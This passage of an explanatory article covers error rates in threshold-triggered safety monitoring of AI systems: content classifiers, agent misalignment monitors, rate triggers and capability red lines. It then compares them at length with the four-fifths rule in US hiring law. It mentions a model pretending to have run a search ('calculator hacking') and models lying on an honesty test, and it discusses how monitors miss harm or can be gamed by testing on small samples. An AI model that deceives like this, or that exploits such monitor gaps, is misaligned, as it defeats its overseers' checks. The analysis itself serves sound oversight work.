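# False alarms and missed signals in threshold-triggered safety monitoring of AI systems

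## What is a safety trigger, and in what two ways can it fail?

A safety trigger is a rule that starts a prescribed action when a measured number crosses a threshold. Smoke detectors and bank-fraud alerts work this way, and so do many of the measures AI developers use to limit harm. For example, a high score from a program that looks for dangerous content cuts off a chatbot's reply. A rise in some bad behaviour starts an investigation. A strong result on a test of hacking skill requires the developer to add safeguards before release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists this mechanism as "threshold detection".

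Every such rule can fail by firing when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by not firing when something is wrong (a miss).

### From score to action

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, programs that score text to sort it into categories. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version meant to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. While Claude writes a reply, a formula called a probe, which takes very little compute, produces a running score for how harmful the exchange looks. It calculates this score from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each word, and smooths it over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not set it off. If the score crosses a first threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which scores the question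 and answer together. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

When a classifier cuts off a reply from Claude, the text ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*. A developer building on Claude must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, clear the conversation, or send the request to another Claude model. The refusal arrives as a successful response rather than an error, so a developer who monitors only error counts won't notice it, whether or not it was warranted.

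The score is only a proxy for harm, and someone has to choose the threshold. For their research versions, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. The probe's threshold can be much looser, because crossing it only triggers a check by the larger classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of live traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

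### Item triggers, rate triggers and red lines

Triggers differ in what they measure, and this decides how anyone could ever find out whether an alarm was right.

| Kind of trigger | What it measures | What counts as the truth | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item trigger | A score for one exchange, account or agent run | Whether that item is in fact harmful | Stop the reply, call in a human reviewer |
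| Rate trigger | How often a behaviour occurs across many items, often against an earlier rate | Whether the underlying rate has really changed | Investigate, recalibrate, suspend a feature |
| Red line | A model's results on tests of capability or behaviour | Whether the model has really reached the level fixed in advance | Add safeguards, delay or withhold release |

The classifier that stops a reply is an item trigger. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes another, for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by, for example, running commands and editing files. The monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as moving sensitive data or deleting things, and it can stop the conversation. It runs alongside the agent rather than checking each action beforehand, so a deletion may already have happened when the monitor catches it.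 OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did. That review is at least possible with an item trigger, because a person can open the record and judge the case.

With a rate trigger, the question moves from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?", as Xie (2026) puts it in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. The monitor scores each interaction, combines the scores into a running statistic, and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a set level. That level is chosen to keep false alarms rare as long as the system's behavior hasn't changed.

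*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.8 cases of hateful content per 100,000 ChatGPT replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from its successor, GPT-5.4. A rule that called for an investigation whenever a rate doubled would have fired, although no single reply could have revealed the change. But for many behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues point out that changes to the models' standing instructions make this comparison less clear. Still, a rule that compared this week with an earlier week when the rate was unusually low could fire even without a new model.

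Red lines apply to a whole model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, this duty begins during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet this definition. The company said at that stage that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level.

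Evaluators have to infer from tests whether a model "can" do something in many hardened systems, and a model may fail a test for reasons other than inability. Developers therefore often act before a model reaches the red line. Google DeepMind (2025) builds its safety framework around "early-warning evaluations" and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. An alert line is a lower test score set to trigger before the red line.

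A red line can also concern behaviour. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set two such thresholds: a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes both and calls them nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. A line that permits a model to lie in almost half of the test cases is hard to defend. By contrast, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) leaves the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Judgment may well catch what a crude number misses, but its error rate is harder to know, because nobody can calculate in advance how often a committee will err, as one can for a fixed rule.

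### Counting the errors

Suppose an item trigger has monitored 1,000 exchanges, and careful reviewers have since established which were dangerous. The counts are invented.

| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 (true alarms) | 45 (false alarms) | 125 |
| **Silence** | 20 (misses) | 855 (correct silence) | 875 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the trigger, 45 of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that did not set it off, 20 of 100, or 20%. Power is the share of dangerous cases that the trigger caught, 80%. Both rates come from the table's columns, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines them this way for monitors of language models. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error.

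Precision is the share of alarms that are true. In the top row, that is 80 of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of everything monitored that is dangerous, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases that set off the trigger, with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 5%, while 36% of alarms are false. If danger becomes rarer or more common and the trigger stays the same, only the share of alarms that are false changes.

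The false-alarm rate can also be confused with the flag rate, the share of all cases that set off the trigger (12.5% in the table). The 0.05% in Anthropic's trial is a flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused, which includes both attacks and innocent questions, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, presents it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%, but it could be a good deal lower. Finding out would require checking which of the refused queries should have been refused.

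Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter when the volume is large. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on setting thresholds for classifiers, describes an email filter whose 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate messages to human analysts every day. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750. That difference of half a percentage point would hardly show in an ordinary accuracy test, but it gives the analysts 50% more false alarms to review.

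### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

A hypothetical classifier scores exchanges from 0 to 100. Harmless exchanges average 40 points and harmful ones 60. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of the group's average. Because the two curves overlap, a chemistry student's innocent question may score 57 and a well-disguised request for a weapon 48, in which case no threshold classifies both correctly.

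| Alarm above | False-alarm rate | Miss rate if harmful exchanges average 60 | Miss rate if harmful exchanges average 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 84% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 prevents most of the false alarms but lets half of the harmful exchanges through. Lowering it to 40 catches more harmful exchanges but causes more false alarms. So if a developer reports fewer false alarms after adjusting the threshold on the same classifier, the system is also missing more harmful exchanges.

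The last column shows a better classifier, which raises the average score of harmful exchanges to 70 and leaves the scores of harmless ones unchanged. At a threshold of 60, its false-alarm rate is still 2%, but its miss rate falls from 50% to 16%. At a threshold of 55, both error rates are about 7%. The weaker classifier cannot get both rates that low at any threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with power on the vertical axis, the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and a point for every possible threshold. The weaker classifier's curve passes through 50% power at 2% false alarms and 84% power at 16%. A score that carried no information would trace the diagonal, because it would flag harmful and harmless exchanges at equal rates. Changing the threshold only moves a trigger along its curve, so getting more power at the same false-alarm rate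 requires a better signal.

Schirmer and colleagues measured how much the choice of signal matters. They monitored a small language model, Mistral-7B, as it solved mathematical problems step by step, and treated wrong solutions as the unsafe outcome. Their score measures safety, so the alarm sounds when it drops below the threshold. They tested scores from a separate model trained to grade each step and scores based on Mistral-7B's confidence in its own words, which requires no extra computation. With thresholds set to tolerate false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the separate grader caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the confidence score caught about half. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the signal matters. At a fixed refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, combining their probe with a small external classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone,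 apparently because the two make partly different mistakes.

### Random error and bias

Even with a good signal and a sensible threshold, the measurement behind a trigger may be off. Random error comes from using a limited sample. If the true rate of a behaviour is 17.8 per 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 will typically contain about 18 cases, give or take 4. A sample of a million will typically contain about 178, give or take 13. Ten times the data therefore cuts the random error in the estimated rate to about a third, from 4 per 100,000 to 1.3.

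Bias is error in a consistent direction that collecting more data does not remove. Williams and colleagues found a large bias when they tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They gave it the openings of real conversations that people had held with an earlier model and graded its replies. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The true figure after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the gap remained, so the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.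 Simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the bias, and a rule to delay release at, say, 10 cases per 100,000 would not have been triggered.

Comparing a forecast with the outcome exposed this bias, but it cannot expose every kind of bias. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders before and after release, so if a grader overlooks some form of deception, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be too low and will still agree.

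The four-fifths rule in American employment law is a simpler trigger to study. Under this 1978 federal guideline, a hiring process is suspect when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule compares a single ratio with a fixed threshold, much like a rule that fires when a model's rate of misbehaviour doubles. Over nearly fifty years, statisticians have worked out in detail how often it flags fair employers and misses unfair ones.

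## How often did the four-fifths rule give the wrong answer?

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in August 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Seven years earlier, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court had ruled that a hiring requirement can be illegal even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, if it shuts out one group more than another and has no real connection to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and the guidelines call it "adverse impact". Almost every hiring process produces somewhat different results for different groups, so investigators needed a way to decide which differences to look into.

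The four-fifths rule compares each group's hiring rate, the share of its applicants who are hired, with the highest group's rate. In an example from the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The three lower rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate falls below four-fifths and triggers the rule.

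The regulation (29 CFR 1607.4D, text from EEOC 2024) has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below four-fifths may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, investigators may consider data from a longer period or results from the same test elsewhere. An employer whose process has an adverse impact must change it or justify it, usually by showing that the process predicts job performance.

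The guidelines are still formally in force in late 2026, although the Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in June in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that federal agencies have had orders since April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The EEOC plans to withdraw its version of the guidelines from January 2027, but private plaintiffs and states will still be able to sue under the statute itself, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

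Counting the rule's errors requires a definition of a right answer. Statisticians usually assume that an employer's methods give each group some underlying chance of being hired, and that one year's hires are a random draw from it. A false alarm is then an alarm at an employer who gives every group the same chance. Chance matters a good deal here because investigators use the observed ratio to judge a test or an interview that the employer will probably go on using. Someone who cares only about what happened to this year's applicants could argue that chance is irrelevant, since the ratio describes what happened to them.

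### Alarms at fair employers

The rule was about a year old when the journal *Management Science* published two analyses of its error rates. In *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Greenberg (1979) calculated how often chance alone would trigger the rule and how often the rule would miss a real disparity, for two or three groups and a range of true pass rates. Both error rates were high in many situations. Greenberg concluded that the rule would miss many cases of real discrimination and would flag fair practices "a substantial fraction of the time".

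A short calculation shows where such errors come from. Suppose an employer hires from two groups at the same true rate of 50%, and 50 people from each group apply. The true ratio is 1, but the observed ratio will scatter around it. The natural logarithm of the ratio is easier to work with, because its scatter roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero. The standard error, which is the typical size of that scatter, is

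√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

where p is a group's true selection rate and n is its number of applicants. Here each of the two terms is 0.5/25, or 0.02, so the standard error is √0.04, or 0.2. The rule fires below a ratio of 0.8, whose logarithm is −0.223. That point lies 1.12 standard errors below zero, and about 13% of a bell curve lies beyond it. An employer who treats men and women exactly alike therefore has a 13% chance of an alarm on behalf of the women.

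The same employer also has a 13% chance of an alarm that men are being selected too rarely, because the rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. The chance of an alarm for either group is therefore about 26%. With three groups of 50, the chance of at least one alarm rises to about half.

| True rate in both groups | Applicants per group | Expected hires per group | Alarm for one named group | Alarm for either group |
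|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 13% | 26% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 10% |

At a selection rate of 50%, going from 50 applicants per group to 200 nearly removes the problem. At a rate of 10%, 200 applicants per group are far too few, and the employer does worse than one with 50 per group and a 50% rate. This is because the product np in each denominator of the formula is the expected number of hires, so having many applicants does little to steady the ratio if the employer hires only a few of them.

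These examples favor the rule because they assume groups of equal size. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who put applicants through two stages of selection. In their first study, minority and majority applicants came from identical populations, so every alarm was false. They varied the number of applicants (200, 400 or 2,000) and the minority's share of the pool. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the rule raised a false alarm in 10% to 35% of the simulations. The risk was greatest in fairly ordinary hiring rounds, with 200 to 400 applicants and fewer than 50 hires.

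If 12% of 200 applicants belong to a minority, that is 24 people. An employer who picks 20 of the 200 at random will hire 2.4 of the 24 on average. If two are hired, the minority's hiring rate is 8.3%, against 10.2% for everyone else, and the ratio of 0.81 is just above the rule's 0.8 threshold. If only one is hired, the rates are 4.2% and 10.8%, and the ratio drops to 0.39. An investigator who saw only the second ratio would suspect gross discrimination, although the two outcomes differ by a single hire.

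In a second study, Roth and colleagues assumed that the groups' average scores differed by as much as researchers typically find on real selection tests. An employer who used a test of cognitive ability followed by a structured interview would then break the rule about 75% of the time. Most of these alarms would reflect a real difference in selection rates, so they would not be false in Greenberg's sense. But whether the employer has done anything wrong depends on how well the test predicts job performance, which the ratio of selection rates does not measure.

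### Would one more hire reverse the result?

The agencies knew that the rule was weak when numbers were small. Their 1979 answers described an employer that hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, and their ratio is 75%, which is below the rule's 80% threshold. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies wrote that it is generally inappropriate to act on a disparity when moving a single hire would put the disadvantaged group ahead. This is called the "flip-flop" check, or the N-of-1 rule.

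The second 1979 analysis, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (Boardman, 1979), suggests a way to find out how much the check helps. It assumes that an employer has a fixed number of places to fill, so one can compute the exact probability of each error. In the agencies' example there are 19 places, so a fair process is like drawing 19 names at random from 100 applicants, 20 of whom are Black.

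That draw satisfies the rule for both groups only if it produces exactly four Black hires. With fewer, the Black hiring rate is too low, and with more, the white rate is too low. A fair draw produces exactly four Black hires 24% of the time. The rule flags adverse impact against Black applicants in 44% of draws and against white applicants in the remaining 32%.

The flip-flop check cancels the alarm when there are three Black hires, but not when there are two or fewer, because moving one hire would then still leave the white rate higher. This cuts the false-alarm rate for Black applicants from 44% to 21%, but it also makes the rule miss more real bias. If the process gives Black applicants half the white hiring rate on average, the rule alone misses the bias 14% of the time, and adding the check raises that to 35%.

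The check works much like a stricter threshold, and it adds no information to the employer's 19 hires. The agencies' other remedy was better in this respect. They would treat the lower rate as adverse impact if it lasted long enough to form a pattern. Waiting for more hires reduces both kinds of error, but a biased process continues in the meantime.

### Disparities that pass unnoticed

The same formula gives the rate of misses. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, with 50 applicants in each group. The true ratio is then 0.7, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(0.020 + 0.037), or about 0.24. The rule misses this disparity if the observed ratio is above 0.8. On the logarithmic scale, 0.8 is 0.134 above 0.7, or 0.56 standard errors, so this happens about 29% of the time. With 200 applicants per group, the miss rate falls to 13%.

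More data does not help with every disparity. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the rule fires about half the time at any sample size. Suppose a very large employer has 10,000 applicants from each group and hires 50% of one and 42% of the other. The true ratio is 0.84, so the rule will almost never fire, although 800 fewer people from the second group get jobs. There is very little random error at this sample size, and the rule misses the disparity because of where the agencies set the threshold. Their exception for smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant is meant for such cases, but somebody has to look beyond the ratio to invoke it.

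One way to reduce false alarms is to add a test of statistical significance, which estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large between groups with equal true rates. Roth and colleagues applied a test whenever the rule fired in their simulations, and it removed many of the false alarms, but adding a test also removes true ones. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small*, compared several significance tests and found that all had low power in small samples. The standard test for a difference between two proportions did reasonably well by comparison, except in extremely small samples. They advised against Fisher's exact test, which Roth and colleagues had used for pools of 200 and 400, because it is too cautious and misses more real differences.

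In the earlier example, with true selection rates of 50% and 35% and 50 applicants per group, the standard significance test at the usual 5% level misses the difference about two-thirds of the time, while the four-fifths rule misses it 29% of the time. An employer with a few dozen applicants could discriminate quite heavily and still pass a significance test in most years, so on these numbers the test can't replace the rule at a small employer.

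### Counting passes or counting failures

Even with unlimited data, the rule's result can depend on whether the ratio compares pass rates or failure rates. Suppose 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test. The ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which is above four-fifths. But the failure rates are 2% and 10%, so members of the second group fail five times as often.

The agencies' own answers include an example of this problem, in which an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record. Nationwide, this would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The pass rates of 90% and 96% give a ratio of about 0.94, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The agencies said they would find adverse impact despite the rule, because the nationwide figures were statistically reliable and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. That conclusion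 seems right.

The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in failure rates when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of the best-performing group pass, another group's pass rate must fall below 78.4% to trigger the rule, and by then its members fail almost 11 times as often. When hardly anyone passes, a small gap can trigger it. If the best group's pass rate is 5%, a gap of just over one percentage point is enough. Comparing failure rates instead makes the ratio unstable when few people fail. In a test with 100 people per group and a failure rate of 2%, the ratio would depend on about two failures in each group.

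The same choice arises with safety figures for AI models. If one model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and its successor refuses 90%, the refusal rate has dropped by about 8%, which may look tolerable in a release report. But the share of dangerous requests that the model answers has risen fivefold, from 2% to 10%. A change like this could easily set off a trigger based on one rate but not a trigger based on the other.

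### A first screen rather than a verdict

In the preamble to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the agencies called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb for keeping investigators' attention on serious discrepancies, and they never presented it as an accurate test. They rejected requests from some employers and professionals for a significance test instead, as well as objections from some civil rights groups that the rule would tolerate unlawful discrimination. They argued that statistical significance could not be the main criterion because most employers hire too few people for most jobs. In their answers of March 1979, they added that even a large real difference is likely to fail a significance test in a small sample, as Collins and Morris found three decades later.

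They also denied that the rule let employers discriminate by up to 20%. An alarm justified only a first inference and a request for more information, and an employer could have broken the law without triggering one.

This is a reasonable defence of a simple screen. A false-alarm rate of 13% does little harm if the next step is to ask for three more years of hiring records, and any personnel office can compute a ratio. Roth and colleagues trace the rule to an advisory committee on testing, which suggested it partly because significance tests might be too difficult for many of the people who would have to enforce the law. They also note that the EEOC adopted the rule without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would behave. The wish for a simple rule doesn't explain that omission, since Greenberg's calculation was already possible in 1977.

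The defence also assumes that the second step is cheap, but validating a test takes a proper study, which may be expensive for an employer. The American Psychological Association, commenting on the draft guidelines, warned that rigid enforcement of the duty to look for alternative tests would be a "substantial and expensive burden", particularly for smaller employers. The rule also gives the wrong answer most often for smaller employers. An employer who fears the second step can avoid it by watching the ratio and adjusting who gets hired, and this incentive is central to the Office of Legal Counsel's objection. Whether or not its constitutional argument is right, a screen is no longer a neutral measurement once the people it measures have a reason to stay on the right side of the threshold.

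### A 25% rise in a model's bad behaviour

An AI monitoring alarm that fires when a rate rises by 25% uses the four-fifths rule's threshold in the other direction. One divided by 0.8 is 1.25, so the same arithmetic applies to both.

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. For each new version of a model, the developer audits 10,000 conversations and compares the rate with that of the previous version. An alarm sounds if the rate has risen by 25% or more. Each audit will find only about 10 cases, so the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.45. A 25% rise is 0.223 on the log scale, which is only half a standard error from zero. Even if the true rate hasn't changed, the alarm will sound about 31% of the time (32% by an exact calculation that treats the counts as whole numbers). Eight cases under the old version and ten under the new are enough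 to trigger it, but if the grader had counted one more borderline case under the old version, there would have been no alarm.

A developer who tracks 20 such behaviours should expect about six false alarms with every release, and more if it repeats the checks between releases. After investigating several false alarms, staff may investigate later alarms less carefully.

| Conversations audited per version | Alarm with no real change | Silence when the rate rises by half | Silence when the rate doubles |
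|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31% | 33% | 11% |
| 40,000 | 16% | 19% | 1% |
| 109,000 | 5% | 7% | below 0.1% |

To cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, the developer needs a standard error of 0.136, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard errors from zero. That takes about 109,000 conversations per version, almost eleven times as many as before. The number needed is inversely proportional to how often the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues found hateful content in GPT-5.2 at a rate of 17.8 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, the developer would need about 610,000 replies per version to use the same trigger.

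A large archive of old conversations is of limited help. Even if the developer has audited a million conversations with the previous version, a sample of 10,000 from the new one still gives a false-alarm rate of about 24%, because most of the error comes from the smaller sample, as it did with the 24 minority applicants in the hiring example. Raising the threshold while keeping the small sample doesn't help much either. With 10,000 conversations per version, a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold slightly above a doubling of the observed rate. The alarm would then miss a true doubling more than half the time.

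The agencies could excuse a noisy ratio because an employer can't hire another thousand people to settle a statistical question. A developer whose model holds millions of conversations can usually audit more of them, though it has to run a grader on each one, so it usually lacks the main excuse for a noisy ratio. The choice of threshold still matters, because a real rise of exactly 25% sets off a 25% trigger only about half the time, however large the audit. To catch such a rise 95% of the time, with false alarms still at 5%, the developer would have to set the alarm at a rise of about 12% and audit roughly 410,000 conversations per version.

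## Should a trigger require statistical significance, a large effect, or both?

The four-fifths rule depends only on the size of a difference, no matter how little data there is. A significance test also depends on the amount of data, so with enough data it will fire at a difference of almost any size.

Suppose a large employer considers 10,000 people from each of two groups and hires 50% of one and 48.5% of the other. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gap divided by its standard error, called z, is 2.1. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96, so this gap is significant even though the second group's hiring rate is 97% of the first's.

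A small employer considers 10 people from each group and hires 8 from one and 5 from the other. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.63, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the standard error of the difference is 21 percentage points and z is 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

A significance trigger would flag the large employer but not the small one, and the four-fifths rule would do the reverse. Neither is obviously right. The large employer's gap amounts to 150 jobs. At the small employer, moving one hire from one group to the other would raise the ratio to 0.86, above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

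### Two or three standard deviations

American courts were using significance before the federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about juries rather than jobs, the Supreme Court examined how a Texas county chose people for grand jury service. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, so a random draw of 870 people would have included about 688 of them. Over 11 years the county had summoned 339. The standard deviation of such a draw is

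√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

and the shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the justices wrote that in large samples a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

A threshold of two standard deviations gives very different error rates from a threshold of three. A fair process will produce a count more than two standard deviations from the expected value about 5% of the time, and more than three about 0.3% of the time. But if bias lowers the expected count by three standard deviations, a trigger set at two will miss it 16% of the time, and a trigger set at three will miss it half the time.

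In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court applied the same measure to a suburban school district near St. Louis, which had hired 15 Black teachers among 405 new teachers in two years. The result depended on the comparison group. In the city and county together, 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate, the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, so the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. In the rest of the county the figure was 5.7%, which gives an expected 23 Black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. The justices sent the case back for the trial court to decide which figure was appropriate. They added that their calculations were meant to show how much this choice mattered, and that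 courts didn't always need such precision.

Even on the lower figure, the district had hired Black teachers at only 65% of the expected rate. As with the small employer, the difference was large, but there was too little data to make it significant. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the ruling, pointed out that such a result would not strengthen the government's case but would not help the district rebut it either.

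### Hair tests in Boston

The First Circuit dealt with the large employer's problem in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested their officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black employees (1.3%) were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 (0.3%) on white employees. The difference was about seven standard deviations from what chance would predict. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs, argued that the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people. The department's experts disputed this.

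About 99% of Black employees' tests and nearly all of white employees' tests were negative, so the ratio of pass rates was 0.99. A lower court ruled for the city, finding that the disparity was statistically significant but not practically significant under the four-fifths rule.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Boston, disagreed. Its judges accepted that a statistically significant difference can be trivial. If a coin lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips, the result is significant, but the excess is one flip in a thousand. They also accepted that a tiny disparity is unlikely to conceal an intent to discriminate, and that trying to remove it may backfire. But they held that plaintiffs with sound evidence of statistical significance need not also prove practical significance to get past the first stage of a case.

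The judges' main reason was that nobody had a generally accepted way to measure whether an effect was large enough to matter. Under the four-fifths rule, a police force that fired 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers would pass if investigators compared the shares who kept their jobs. The judges also argued that the size that matters depends on the harm. A small increase in mild side effects might not make a drug unsafe, but the same increase in deaths could justify withdrawing it.

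They accepted some alarms about small differences because those could be resolved at later stages. An employer can still show that its test is necessary for the job, and the plaintiffs must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. When the case returned in 2016, the First Circuit treated the statistical finding as settling only the first of these three questions. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis' summary, *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, the court let the case continue because a jury could find that following up a positive hair test with random urine tests would have been as accurate as the hair test alone.

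The employment lawyers Maatman and Riley (2014) pointed out that other courts, notably the Tenth Circuit, have taken a different view. Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, objected that companies might now have to spend a lot of time and money looking for small deviations in their hiring, and proposed that courts require practical significance and measure it uniformly. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, also argued for requiring practical significance.

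The judges were right that no single number can define a difference that matters in every case, but this objection is weaker when people can choose a number for one particular harm. If Black employees had tested positive at the white rate, about 12 of their tests would have been positive instead of 55. That difference is hard to call negligible when people's careers are at stake, whatever the ratio of pass rates. A court has to make this judgment after both sides have seen the data, but an AI developer can make it beforehand by writing down the smallest effect that would matter for a given harm.

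### When the ratio becomes a design target

Companies that sell hiring algorithms sometimes cite the four-fifths rule as proof that their products comply with the law. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim argue that this misreads the law, because courts have generally refused to treat the rule's ratio of selection rates as decisive. They also argue that the ratio is a poor measure, partly because it doesn't depend on how many people applied. Significance tests do account for the number of applicants, but when an algorithm screens huge numbers of people, they will find significant differences that are too small to deserve legal action. Raghavan and Kim would have courts weigh both size and significance, without a fixed formula.

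Their more serious concern is that developers can use these tests to build a model. A court applies a test to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants, but a developer can run it on a draft model, remove the data that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A model that passes may still be useless, since one that picked applicants at random would pass too. The developer also usually chooses the test data, and adding well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group will shrink the measured gap without changing the model. If an alarm requires statistical significance, choosing a smaller dataset also makes an alarm less likely.

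Raghavan and Kim see some value in the pressure to pass a fairness test. Several models may be about equally accurate but differ substantially in how they treat each group, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to look for the least unequal one.

The incentive to test on little data also applies to AI safety. If a developer has to add safeguards only when a test of dangerous capability gives a statistically significant result, it can lower the chance of an alarm by recruiting fewer participants. This can happen without bad faith, because large trials are expensive.

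### Four rules applied to the same trial

Imagine a trial in which some volunteers attempt a dangerous task with an AI model's help and others attempt it without. Experts score the results from 0 to 100, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer has decided that an average gain of 10 points is the smallest that matters. It could use any of four rules:

- **Significance alone.** The alarm sounds if the gain is significant at the 5% level.
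- **Effect size alone.** The alarm sounds if the observed gain is at least 10 points.
- **Both.** The alarm sounds only if the gain meets both conditions.
- **A confidence interval.** The developer calculates a range around the observed gain by a method that captures the true gain in 95% of trials, and compares the whole range with 10 points.

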